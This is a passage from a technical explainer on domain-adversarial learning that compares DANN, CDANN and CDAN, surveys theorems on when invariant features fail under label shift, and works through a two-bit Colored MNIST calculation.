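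DANN and CDANN have the same search ranges for their discriminator settings. λ ranges from 0.01 to 100, and the discriminator takes one to about eight steps per extractor step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adapted DomainBed's code for *Towards Principled Disentanglement*, and their copy also uses one set of discriminator sizes for both methods.

A discriminator that receives the class as input can often predict the domain without using the features. In the two-camera example, it would be right 80% of the time from the class alone, whatever the extractor does. The extractor can only remove the information about the domain that the features add to the class, so the ideal end point is still class-conditional invariance. The baseline for judging whether training worked is therefore the accuracy that the class alone allows, rather than chance, which is the baseline for Li and colleagues'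 class discriminators.

Sharing one network across classes helps when some classes are small, though a shared network may miss differences that a separate one would find. Other versions differ more from the original. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) also uses the name CDANN, but its method gives a single discriminator a map of the image regions behind a prediction and uses the class only to weight the loss. This weighting does not make the discriminator compare images within the same class. Scores for "CDANN" in different papers can therefore come from different algorithms.

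### CDAN, a different method with a similar name

*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed the conditional domain adversarial network, or CDAN. Because the target has no labels in domain adaptation, CDAN's discriminator receives the label classifier's predicted class probabilities instead of true classes. CDAN is easy to confuse with CDANN, and *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for adaptation when class proportions change, uses the name CDANN for Long and colleagues' method.

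CDAN multiplies every feature by every predicted probability. Suppose an image has the features (2, 1), and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9 for rabbit and 0.1 for deer. The discriminator receives a rabbit block of (1.8, 0.9) and a deer block of (0.2, 0.1). When a prediction is confident, the predicted class's block is close to the original features and the other blocks are close to zero, so one discriminator can treat the classes differently. Appending the probabilities to the features worked less well in Long and colleagues' tests.

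With 2,048 features and 65 classes, the product would have 133,120 entries. When it would have more than 4,096, Long and colleagues instead approximate it by multiplying the features and the probabilities by fixed random matrices, then multiplying the two results entry by entry.

A variant called CDAN+E gives less weight to images with uncertain predictions:

weight = 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities.

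The weight is 2 for a completely certain prediction and 1.5 for an even split between two classes. It never falls below 1, so every image counts at least half as much as one with a completely certain prediction.

With a perfect discriminator, CDAN and DANN would have the same ideal end point, which is marginal invariance. The classifier computes the predicted probabilities from the features, so if the features have the same overall distribution in both domains, the products of features and probabilities do too. The converse also holds, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the blocks of products add up to the original features. Any advantage of CDAN has to come from making differences easier for an imperfect discriminator to find. This fits Long and colleagues' motivation, which is that features form a cluster for each class, and training can fool a discriminator while some clusters remain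 unmatched. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) gives a similar reason for choosing CDAN over DANN.

CDAN therefore shares DANN's problem with label shift. Long and colleagues write that the average product consists of the average features of each class, but their formula omits each class's share of the data, which multiplies that class's average. With perfect predictions in the two-camera example, the average rabbit block is four times as large at the first camera as at the second, even though the rabbits look the same. *RLSbench* includes versions of DANN and CDAN that reweight the examples to correct for this. This requires the target's class proportions, which are usually unknown during training. *Mind the Class Weight Bias* (2017) estimates them by counting predicted labels.

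In the original experiments with ResNet-50, CDAN performed much better than DANN. The gap was larger on Office-Home than on Office-31, which has about half as many classes.

| Average target accuracy | Source only | DANN | CDAN | CDAN+E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office-31 | 76.1% | 82.2% | 86.6% | 87.7% |
| Office-Home | 46.1% | 57.6% | 63.8% | 65.8% |

Long and colleagues took baseline results from earlier papers where the test protocol was the same. When the developers of DALIB, a library of domain adaptation methods, ran DANN on Office-31, it reached 86.4%, almost the same as CDAN in the table. Their source-only network also scored higher, at 79.5%, so better training probably explains much of DANN's higher score and might raise CDAN's too.

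### Wrong predicted labels

CDANN needs the true class of every example, either to select the discriminator for that class or to provide the class as input to a shared discriminator. In domain adaptation, the target examples have no such labels, and using predicted labels instead can align the wrong classes.

Suppose the target data are infrared photos of 50 rabbits and 50 deer. The classifier recognizes every rabbit but mistakes 40 of the deer for rabbits, so its "rabbit" group has 90 images, 44% of them deer. Matching this group to the rabbits in the source data pulls the features of those 40 deer towards rabbit features. The classifier then becomes more confident that they are rabbits, and the next round of matching starts with the same wrong labels.

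The weights in CDAN+E help only if wrong predictions are uncertain. Long and colleagues found that incorrect predictions tended to have much lower values of e^(−H) than correct ones. But a confident mistake still gets almost full weight, and training can turn an uncertain mistake into a confident one.

In the worst case, target rabbits get the features of source deer and target deer get the features of source rabbits. If the classes are equally common, the source error can be zero and the discriminator can perform at chance while every target prediction is wrong. CDANN with true target labels would detect this swap, because its rabbit discriminator would receive clearly different features from the two domains.

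Even with true labels, CDANN can remove useful features when the mix of examples within a class differs between domains. If one camera records mostly fawns and another mostly adult deer, CDANN trains the extractor to discard body size, which may help tell deer from rabbits. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* gives counterexamples in which a model satisfies class-conditional invariance and still fails on new domains, and argues that methods need to account for such variation within classes.

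| Method | What it matches across domains | Labels it needs | What it assumes stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DANN | The overall distribution of features | True labels in the source; none in the target | Class proportions, and the class that each feature value indicates |
| CDANN | The distribution of features within each true class | True labels in every domain it matches | The mix of examples within each class; class proportions may vary between training domains |
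| CDAN | The distribution of features multiplied by predicted class probabilities | True labels in the source; predictions in both domains | The same as DANN; it also relies on mostly correct target predictions |

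## What has been proved about invariant features

In 2019, three groups of researchers proved that domain-adversarial training can fail on the target even when it fully achieves its objective. The features can match perfectly across domains and predict the source labels perfectly, yet a classifier that uses them can still swap rabbits and deer in the target. If class proportions differ between the domains, perfect matching makes errors unavoidable. Later theorems establish what one has to add or assume to prevent these failures.

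### Perfectly matched features that fail

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the input is a single number. Source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 below 1.5. A classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, labels every example in both domains correctly.

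Suppose the extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. The features then have the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1 in both domains, so no discriminator can beat chance. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of this range in the source and to the lower half in the target. Whatever a classifier predicts for a feature value, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. So for every classifier,

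source error + target error = 1.

For example, a classifier that predicts 1 above 0.6 has a source error of 0.1 and a target error of 0.9. Moving the threshold to 0.5 cuts the source error to 0 but raises the target error to 1.

Plain training on the original inputs would have done better. Suppose the classifier predicts 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it. Any interval that fits the source perfectly starts at −0.5 and ends at 0 or above, and its target error is at most 0.5.

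The Ben-David bound still holds after the alignment, because the joint error rises by as much as half the divergence falls:

| | Source error | Half the divergence | Joint error | Limit on target error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original inputs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Aligned features | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

DANN's objective leaves out the joint error, so the alignment looks like pure progress.

Another extractor would have worked. It adds 1 to source inputs as before, but turns a target input x into 2 − x, which reverses the order of the target examples. The features match perfectly again, and label 1 belongs to the upper half in both domains. DANN's objective has the same value for both extractors, so it doesn't favor the one that works.

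### An upper bound with labelling rules

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces the joint error with something easier to interpret. Let f_S(z) be the probability of class 1 given the feature value z in the source, and f_T(z) the same probability in the target. These functions are the labelling rules of the two domains. Then

target error ≤ source error + divergence + average of |f_S(z) − f_T(z)|.

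One can average over either domain and use the smaller result. The divergence here omits the factor of 2 and uses a slightly different family of tests.

In the example with shifted intervals, the labelling rules disagree at every feature value, so the last term is 1. Colour in Colored MNIST is a less extreme case. Its overall distribution is the same in training and test, so the divergence is zero. The colour-only model has a training error of 15%, and the probability of each label given the colour changes by 0.75 between training and test. The bound on test error is therefore 0.15 + 0 + 0.75 = 0.90, which equals the model's actual test error of 90%.

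If the two labelling rules agree, the last term disappears, and matched features with a low source error guarantee a low target error. The rules have to agree on the features the network has learned, and agreement on the original inputs does not ensure this. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a single rule labels the inputs of both domains correctly, but the domains' labelling rules no longer agree after the extractor maps the inputs to features.

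### A lower bound when class proportions differ

The classes in that example are equally common in both domains. Zhao and colleagues prove that when class proportions differ, errors are unavoidable for any extractor that matches the features perfectly. Their proof has four steps and measures the distance between two distributions as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with base-2 logarithms so that it lies between 0 and 1.

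1. The classifier computes its predictions from the features alone. The distance between the predicted class proportions in the two domains is therefore at most the distance between the features.
2. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the true class proportions in the two domains is at most the sum of three distances: from true to predicted proportions in the source, from predicted proportions in the source to those in the target, and from predicted to true proportions in the target.
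3. Within a domain, the distance between true and predicted proportions is at most the square root of the error.
4. It follows that label distance − feature distance ≤ √(source error) + √(target error). The square of the right-hand side is at most twice the sum of the errors.

If the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance, this gives

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (label distance − feature distance)².

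Suppose the source has 50% rabbits and 50% deer, and the target has 90% rabbits and 10% deer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these proportions is 0.147, and its square root is 0.383. If the features are perfectly matched, the source and target errors must sum to at least ½ × 0.383², or about 7.3%. This bound holds even with a separate extractor for each domain, because the argument depends only on the features that reach the classifier.

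The combined error is often much higher than the bound. Zhao and colleagues point out that the errors in their own example sum to 1, although the bound is zero because both domains have the same class proportions. The bound is also loose for the rabbits and deer. With perfectly matched features, the classifier predicts "rabbit" for the same fraction p of images in both domains. It must then be wrong about at least |p − 0.5| of the source images and |p − 0.9| of the target images, which sum to at least 40%. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, apply this stronger bound to demographic groups with different rates of a disease, and note that all of the resulting error may fall on one group.

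In domain adaptation, the error tends to fall on the target because training keeps the source error low. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) prove in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that with perfectly matched features and no source error, the target error is at least the difference in class proportions. They tested this on artificial data with one cluster of points per class, a source split 50/50 and a target split 10/90. With these proportions, a network that meets both conditions can reach at most 60% target accuracy. DANN reached 59.1%, while a network trained only on the source reached 89.4%.

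Imperfect matching reduces the forced error. If the best possible discriminator is right 60% of the time on an equal mix of source and target images, the predicted class proportions can differ by up to 0.2 between the domains, and the two errors must sum to at least 20%. The forced error disappears only when the discriminator can reach 70% accuracy, which is what it would get from knowing only each image's class. A perfect classifier therefore requires features that let the discriminator reach at least 70%, so a discriminator stuck at that accuracy does not show that DANN has failed here.

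The same count of forced errors applies to two training domains in domain generalization. Both domains have labels, so the label loss includes these errors and training can balance them against invariance.

### What the extractor discards

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) traces the problem to information that the extractor throws away. In its example, source points fill the upper left and lower right quarters of a square, and target points fill the other two. The label is 1 in the upper half in both domains. The extractor may keep either the vertical or the horizontal position of a point, and each has the same distribution in both domains.

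Horizontal and vertical position also each predict the source labels perfectly, because every source point in the upper half is on the left. In the target, vertical position still predicts every label correctly, but the rule "left means 1" is always wrong. Horizontal position is therefore a spurious feature that satisfies marginal invariance, and nothing in DANN's objective favours removing it. In this example, the same rule labels the inputs in both domains, and a perfectly predictive invariant feature exists. Even under these two strong conditions, no method could determine which feature to keep from labelled source points and unlabelled target points.

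An extractor may give many inputs the same feature value. The probability of a label given that value is an average over those inputs, weighted by how common each one is in the domain. If the mix of inputs differs between domains, the average usually differs too. Only an invertible extractor, whose output determines the input, is certain to preserve a labelling rule that the domains share. But an invertible extractor cannot make domains overlap if they did not overlap before, so aligning such domains requires discarding information. Johansson and colleagues prove that replacing inputs with features can never increase the divergence in the Ben-David bound or reduce the joint error.

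They also argue that matching is stricter than necessary. A classifier can work on the target if the source covers it, meaning that source examples occur wherever target examples do, even if their frequencies differ. Their bound is

target error ≤ reweighted source error + uncovered share + information loss.

Where the source density is above a chosen threshold, the reweighting multiplies each source error by the ratio of target density to source density. Elsewhere, the weight is 1. The uncovered share is how much the target outweighs the source in the regions below the threshold. For example, if source features form four equal clusters and target features fall evenly into two of them, DANN has a difference to remove, but the uncovered share is zero. If 20% of the target features instead fell into a fifth cluster with no source examples, the uncovered share would be 20%. *From Approximation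 to Emergence*, a theory of deep learning from 2026, similarly argues that matching distributions cannot create labels where the source has no information.

The information loss is the extra target error that arises when the information the extractor discarded matters more in the target domain than in the source domain. It is zero if the extractor is invertible. Otherwise, measuring it requires target labels.

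Johansson and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by training DANN with MNIST as the source and a version of MNIST with some digits removed as the target. The source covered the target completely, yet DANN's target error rose steadily as they removed more digits. They then froze DANN's features and trained a new classifier on them with target labels. This classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on the target, so the features still separated the target digits. This does not show that the joint error was small, because a small joint error requires one classifier to work in both domains. A new classifier trained on target labels would also be perfect in Zhao and colleagues' example.

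### Relaxed alignment

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues turn coverage into a training objective. They require only that no feature value be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source, so β = 0 means exact matching. In the rabbit and deer example, rabbits are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as common in the target, so β must be at least 0.8 to permit a perfect classifier. A larger β weakens the guarantee, because it multiplies any error that remains in the source.

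Several versions of DANN built on this principle were tested on MNIST and USPS, two collections of handwritten digits. The source data always contained equal numbers of all ten digits. The last column gives the range over two versions, each with three values of β.

| Source → target | Digits in target | Source only | DANN | Relaxed versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 71.6–81.0% |
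| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 48.7–67.5% |
| MNIST → USPS | All | 66.7% | 78.5% | 72.3–82.0% |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 68.2–86.6% |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 34.7–45.4% |
| USPS → MNIST | All | 49.4% | 81.9% | 58.5–78.8% |

With half of the digits missing, DANN did worse than source-only training in three of four cases, and most relaxed versions did better than DANN. With all the digits present, relaxing could make performance much worse, as in the last row. The results also varied widely with β, and a user without target labels has no reliable way to choose it.

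Relaxed alignment still allows the extractor to swap classes. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues assume that chains of similar examples with the same label connect the target to the source. Suppose the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target contains medium-sized and large ones. A series of dogs, each slightly larger than the last, connects the source dogs to the largest target dog. If the extractor gives similar inputs similar features, and source cats and dogs have well-separated features, no step in the series can cross from the dog region to the cat region.

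Their theorem allows for exceptions:

target error ≤ (1 + β) × source error + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃.

Here δ₁ is the share of target features that break the limit on frequency, δ₂ is the share of source examples outside the well-separated groups, and δ₃ is the share of target examples without a suitable chain. With β = 0.8, a source error of 2%, δ₁ and δ₂ at 1% and δ₃ at 5%, the limit on target error is 15.2%. The assumption fails completely in Zhao and colleagues' example, where a gap separates the domains. It may hold for many real images, which could help explain why DANN often works better than its objective alone would justify.

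### Generalized label shift and reweighting

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, keep exact matching but first correct the class proportions. Ordinary label shift requires rabbits to look the same in the source and target domains, whereas generalized label shift requires only that the network can compute features in which they do. Such features are called class-conditionally invariant.

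If it holds, each class has the same error rate in both domains. The target error is an average of these rates, weighted by the target's class proportions, so it cannot exceed the source error rate of the worst class. A classifier that misses 10% of source rabbits and 20% of source deer has a target error of at most 20%, whatever the proportions.

One can train for this without target labels by giving each source class a weight equal to its share of the target divided by its share of the source. In the example with a 50/50 source and a 90/10 target, the weights are 1.8 for rabbits and 0.2 for deer. The extractor then matches the target features to the weighted source features, and a feature that separates the classes perfectly no longer increases the distance.

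Under generalized label shift, one can estimate the weights from predictions. Suppose the classifier above predicts "rabbit" for 83% of the target images.

1. Among source images, 45% are rabbits that it calls rabbits and 10% are deer that it calls rabbits.
2. With weights w_r for rabbits and w_d for deer, the target's predicted share of rabbits must be 0.45w_r + 0.10w_d = 0.83.
3. The same reasoning for predicted deer gives 0.05w_r + 0.40w_d = 0.17.
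4. The solution is w_r = 1.8 and w_d = 0.2, which implies that 90% of the target images are rabbits.

Simply counting the predictions would have given 83%. In practice, Tachet des Combes and colleagues update the estimate after each pass through the data, using a version of this calculation that rules out negative weights.

The estimate depends on the property that training is meant to produce. Suppose the extractor has swapped rabbits and deer in the target, while the classifier is perfect on the source. The classifier then predicts 10% rabbits in the target, and the estimated weights become 0.2 for rabbits and 1.8 for deer. The features match perfectly with these weights, even though every target prediction is wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that once the source error is zero and the weighted features match, the procedure returns whatever weights it is already using, and they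 note that this does not make the weights correct. Matching does imply generalized label shift if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and the regions belong to the same classes in both domains, but this condition assumes that no classes have been swapped.

Still, reweighting helped consistently in the experiments. VisDA tests transfer from synthetic to real images. The altered versions contained only 30% of the source images from half of the classes.

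| Average target accuracy | Source only | DANN | Reweighted DANN | With the true weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, altered proportions | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, altered proportions | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

On the altered datasets, DANN lost most of its advantage over source-only training, and reweighting recovered much of it. On 100 further tasks built from MNIST and USPS with varying class proportions, the reweighted version beat DANN every time, by 6.55 points on average. Each score is the highest test accuracy reached during training, which is a form of test-domain selection. This favours DANN in particular, because its accuracy falls late in training when class proportions differ.

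The original theory requires both domains to have the same set of classes. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) extends the bounds to domains that share only some classes.

### Why one cannot have both kinds of invariance

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that when class proportions differ between domains, features cannot have both marginal and class-conditional invariance unless they lose information about the classes. With two classes, the reason is the same as in the two-camera example that motivated CDANN. If each animal has the same features in both domains, the overall distributions can match only if rabbits and deer have identical features.

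When there are more classes, Luo and Ren assume that no class's feature distribution is a weighted combination of the others. Without this assumption, changes in class proportions can cancel out. For example, if the features of hares were an even mixture of those of rabbits and deer, replacing equal numbers of rabbits and deer with hares would leave the overall feature distribution unchanged.

DANN's penalty and a class-conditional one therefore conflict when they are used together and class proportions differ between domains. The class-balanced discriminator in Li and colleagues' CDANN avoids this conflict by giving every class equal weight before comparing the domains.

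Luo and Ren also show that no extractor can correct the whole shift, because an extractor cannot change how common each class is. Class-conditional invariance is enough for a perfect classifier if the classes have separate features. If the features overlap, the best decision for an ambiguous feature value depends on the class proportions, so one also has to reweight the classifier's training loss.

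Recent work supports the preference for class-conditional invariance, with some caveats. Parikh and colleagues prove that it still holds when class proportions change, as long as the inputs for each class within each group stay the same, while marginal invariance generally does not. On Dutch, one of their tabular datasets, they measured how well models ranked positive cases above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Plain training scored 0.90, marginal invariance 0.71 and class-conditional invariance 0.89. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting*, a 2025 paper on counting objects in images, applies the same reasoning to scenes with different object densities, treating the difference in density as information to preserve. It also notes that its analysis of conditional alignment does not by itself guarantee a lower target error, and that estimated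 target labels introduce further errors.

### Which assumptions would be enough, and who could check them

Several assumptions would make invariant features sufficient for a low target error. Each one concerns target labels at some point.

| Assumption | What it guarantees | What one can check without target labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The labelling rule on the features is the same in both domains | Matched features and a low source error give a low target error | Whether the features match, but not whether the rules agree |
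| Generalized label shift | The target error is at most the source error of the worst class | Whether the target features could be a mixture of the source classes; if not, the assumption is false |
| Chains of similar examples with the same label connect the target to the source | Relaxed alignment and a low source error give a low target error, if the extractor is smooth and separates the source classes | Whether similar examples form chains, but not whether their labels stay the same |
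| The domains share a labelling rule on the inputs, the source covers the target, and the extractor is invertible | The reweighted source error equals the target error | Coverage and invertibility, but not the shared rule |

The gaps in the last column are unavoidable. Reversing every label in any two-class target dataset leaves the unlabelled data unchanged, so a test that uses only those data gives the same result. But a classifier that made no errors before now gets every example wrong. Ruling out the reversed labels requires an assumption about how the domains are related.

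Several labelled source domains can provide evidence for such an assumption. In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) look for features whose distribution within each class is the same in every source, and assume that some of them stay that way in the target. They then use a classifier built on these features to detect failures of methods such as DANN. For example, if the invariant classifier has a target error of at most 15% and disagrees with DANN on 60% of the target examples, DANN must be wrong on at least 45% of them. Measuring the disagreement requires no target labels, but the 15% bound relies on the assumption that the invariance extends to the target, which can fail even for features that are stable across every available source.

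Labelling a random sample of target examples avoids this assumption. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies classifiers that output a set of plausible classes. It concludes that when the shift is unrestricted, a labelled target sample can certify performance within each class, but unlabelled target inputs cannot. If a classifier makes no errors on 50 randomly chosen target examples, its target error is below 6% with 95% confidence. Establishing the same limit for a particular class requires 50 examples of that class.

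## A worked calculation of which features each method keeps

The theorems show that matched features can fail, but not which features DANN or CDANN would keep on a particular dataset. Colored MNIST is simple enough to work this out exactly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces it to two bits, the digit's shape and its colour, which are enough to calculate the best solution for each method.

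### Shape and colour as two bits

The shape bit is 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and the colour bit is 1 for red. As before, shape matches the label in 75% of images in every domain. Colour matches it in 90% of images in the first training domain, 80% in the second, and 10% in the test domain. The classes are equally common, and the two bits are independent given the label.

Shape and colour agree with each other when both match the label or neither does. In the two training domains, the probabilities of this are

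0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70 and 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65.

The last column of the table gives the best possible discriminator's accuracy on an equal mix of the two domains. This accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the domains.

| Property | First training domain | Second training domain | Best discriminator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit is red | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Digit is 5 to 9 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
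| Shape and colour agree | 70% | 65% | 52.5% |
| Within a class, shape matches the label | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Within a class, colour matches the label | 90% | 80% | 55% |

DANN's discriminator does not receive the label, so only the first three rows apply to it. Neither colour nor shape alone carries information about the domain, but together they carry a little, because they agree slightly more often in the first domain. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* leaves feature matching out of its method on this dataset for a similar reason, since the distribution of inputs hardly shifts.

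### DANN prefers colour to shape

With an optimal discriminator, the domain loss is a constant minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two domains' features, so the extractor effectively minimizes

label loss + λ × divergence.

The next table lists these quantities for each choice of features, computed with natural logarithms. For CDANN, the divergence is the average over the two classes. The classifier is the best one for the pooled training data.

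| Features kept | Label loss | Divergence for DANN | Divergence for CDANN | Test loss | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape and colour | 0.354 | 0.00143 | 0.00997 | 1.38 | 10% |
| Colour only | 0.423 | 0 | 0.00997 | 1.72 | 10% |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 75% |
| Neither | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |

Dropping shape raises the label loss by 0.068 and lowers DANN's penalty by 0.00143λ, so it reduces the total loss once λ exceeds about 48. Above that value, DANN's best solution keeps colour, the spurious feature, and discards shape, the stable one. Shape alone would satisfy marginal invariance equally well, but colour predicts the training labels better, so shape alone is not the best solution at any λ.

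Test accuracy is 10% on either side of the threshold, because colour decides the predicted class even when the classifier also uses shape. But the strong penalty makes the wrong predictions more confident. When a test image's colour is misleading but its shape is right, a classifier that uses both features gives the correct class a probability of 35%, while one that uses only colour gives it 15%. The average test loss rises from 1.38 to 1.72. Giving each class a probability of 50% would produce a loss of 0.69.

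Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, ran a similar calculation numerically. They optimized each kind of invariance directly on the colour and the digit, then trained networks on the images for comparison. On the standard Colored MNIST, most of the networks behaved much as the direct optimization predicted. They also warn that enforcing marginal invariance may even increase the test error.

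### CDANN can remove colour, but the signal is faint

CDANN compares images within a class, where colour frequencies differ between the domains but shape frequencies do not. Keeping colour along with shape lowers the label loss by 0.208 but adds a penalty of 0.00997λ. Once λ exceeds about 21, the penalty outweighs this gain and the best solution keeps only shape. Its test accuracy is 75%, the highest that a stable feature allows here.

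The threshold of 21 applies when the domain loss is averaged over examples, as with DomainBed's single discriminator. Li and colleagues' CDANN instead sums the loss over classes and domains, which lowers the threshold to about 5.

The calculation also assumes that the extractor keeps or drops each feature whole. An extractor could instead blur colour, for example by recording the wrong colour for a random share of the images. The best extractor under the training objective would then remove colour gradually as λ rises. It would start to blur colour at a λ of about 12, shape would begin to decide the predicted class at about 23, and a faint trace of colour would remain until about 37.

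These values of λ are large. Ganin and colleagues' schedule never raises λ above 1. DomainBed's search range extends to 100, but only about one in six values drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100 exceeds 21. Even if a search includes such a value, it may discard the resulting model, because colour-based models score higher on held-out training data.

The discriminator also has little to learn from, and even the best one reaches only 55% accuracy. In a batch with 64 images from each domain, about 32 per domain belong to a given class. The true gap in colour is 10 percentage points, but the gap measured in such a batch has a standard error of 8.8 points. Many batches will show almost no gap, and some will show one in the wrong direction. With all 25,000 images from each domain, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points, so the full dataset gives clear evidence that colour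 is unstable, even though the batch used in a single training step gives very little.

More varied domains would lower the threshold. If colour matched the label in 95% and 75% of images instead of 90% and 80%, the pooled data would be the same, but the threshold would fall from 21 to about 5. Other versions of the dataset, such as the one with six training domains in *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (2026), have their own thresholds.

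### When matching within classes would fail

Arjovsky and colleagues write that class-conditional matching could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as their own method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), but would fail if the distribution of digits changed. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every domain, so each feature value must correspond to the same label probabilities everywhere. On Colored MNIST, IRM and class-conditional matching select the same feature because the digit shapes and class proportions are the same in all domains.

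Suppose 80% of the digits in the second training domain are 5 to 9, instead of 50%, and the label still comes from the shape with a 25% chance of a flip. In both domains, a digit from 5 to 9 has a 75% chance of having label 1, so shape satisfies IRM's condition. But among images with label 1, digits from 5 to 9 make up 75% in the first domain and 92% in the second. Among images with label 0, they make up 25% and 57%. Both gaps are larger than colour's gap of 10 points, so CDANN would penalize the stable feature more heavily than the spurious one.

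The reverse happens if the class proportions change and the shapes within each class stay the same. Suppose 80% of the images in the second domain have label 1. Shape now satisfies class-conditional invariance, but the probability that a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 is 75% in the first domain and 92% in the second, so IRM would penalize shape.

Federici and colleagues built both kinds of dataset. When digit frequencies varied, directly optimizing IRM's condition reduced the test error, but class-conditional invariance failed. When label frequencies varied, class-conditional invariance was the only criterion that worked without discarding everything in the picture. A network trained with CDANN still struggled on this second dataset, which they attribute to unstable adversarial training. Networks trained with IRM were far from the optimum on both datasets.

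*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* gives a case where CDANN reaches perfect training accuracy but fails on the test domain. A hidden number s determines the label, which is 1 if s is at least 0. The first input feature is s plus an offset, and the second is the offset itself. The offset is 1 in the first training domain, 2 in the second and 0 in the test domain.

| Domain | s in class 0 | s in class 1 | s + offset in class 0 | s + offset in class 1 |
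| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First training domain | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Second training domain | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Test domain | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

All values are uniformly distributed. The sum has the same distribution within each class in both training domains, and a threshold of 1.5 separates the classes perfectly. At test time, three quarters of class 1 fall below that threshold, and accuracy falls to 62.5%. Subtracting the offset would recover s, which classifies every example correctly, but s violates class-conditional invariance because its distribution within each class differs between the training domains.

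Arjovsky and colleagues argue that such cases are typical. They consider discrete inputs, a fixed labelling rule with random label noise, and domains that differ only in how common each input is. They conclude that, for almost every choice of input frequencies, no informative features satisfy class-conditional invariance exactly, even though the original inputs satisfy IRM's condition.

### Using the spurious attribute as the domain label

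In the examples so far, a domain is a source of data, and the spurious feature varies only between sources. Another common approach is to use the spurious feature itself as the domain label, so that all red digits form one domain and all green digits the other. The discriminator is then trained to predict the colour, which gives it a much stronger signal.

For DANN, this creates a limit on accuracy. Suppose the attribute agrees with the label with probability r, and both classes are equally common.

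1. Class 1 makes up a fraction r of one attribute group and 1 − r of the other, but exact marginal invariance forces the classifier to predict class 1 for the same fraction p of both.
2. The errors in the two groups are at least |p − r| and |p − (1 − r)|, which sum to at least 2r − 1, so the average accuracy over the two groups is at most 1 − (2r − 1)/2 = 1.5 − r.

This is the same count of forced errors as in the example with rabbits and deer. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general form for demographic groups. The appendix of the IRM paper gives an incorrect upper limit of 20% on accuracy when class 1 makes up half of the source and 90% of the target. The correct limit is 60% if the classifier makes no errors on the source.

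The limit of 1.5 − r applies only to data with the training correlation, which may differ at test. The limit on worst-group accuracy still applies at test if the inputs within each combination of label and attribute have the same distribution as in training. Let e₁ and e₀ be the error rates on the two combinations in which label and attribute agree. The classifier predicts class 1 for at least r(1 − e₁) of one attribute group and at most (1 − r) + re₀ of the other. These rates can be equal only if e₁ + e₀ is at least (2r − 1)/r, so worst-group accuracy cannot exceed 1/(2r).

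| Agreement r | DANN: limit on average accuracy | DANN: limit on worst-group accuracy | CDANN: λ above which dropping the attribute pays | Exceptions per class in 5,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 65% | 58.8% | 0.5 | 375 |
| 0.95 | 55% | 52.6% | 2.0 | 125 |
| 0.99 | 51% | 50.5% | 9.1 | 25 |

The limits for DANN hold however good the other features are. In the pooled Colored MNIST data, r is 0.85, so the accuracy limit is 65%. The shape feature is right 75% of the time, so DANN can't keep all of it. A discriminator could use the full feature to guess the colour with 67.5% accuracy. A trained network can exceed these limits if its features are only approximately invariant.

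CDANN avoids the limits because a perfect classifier gives the same output for every example of a class, whatever the attribute. In fairness research, the corresponding requirement on predictions is equalized odds, which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) describes as equal true positive and false positive rates across groups.

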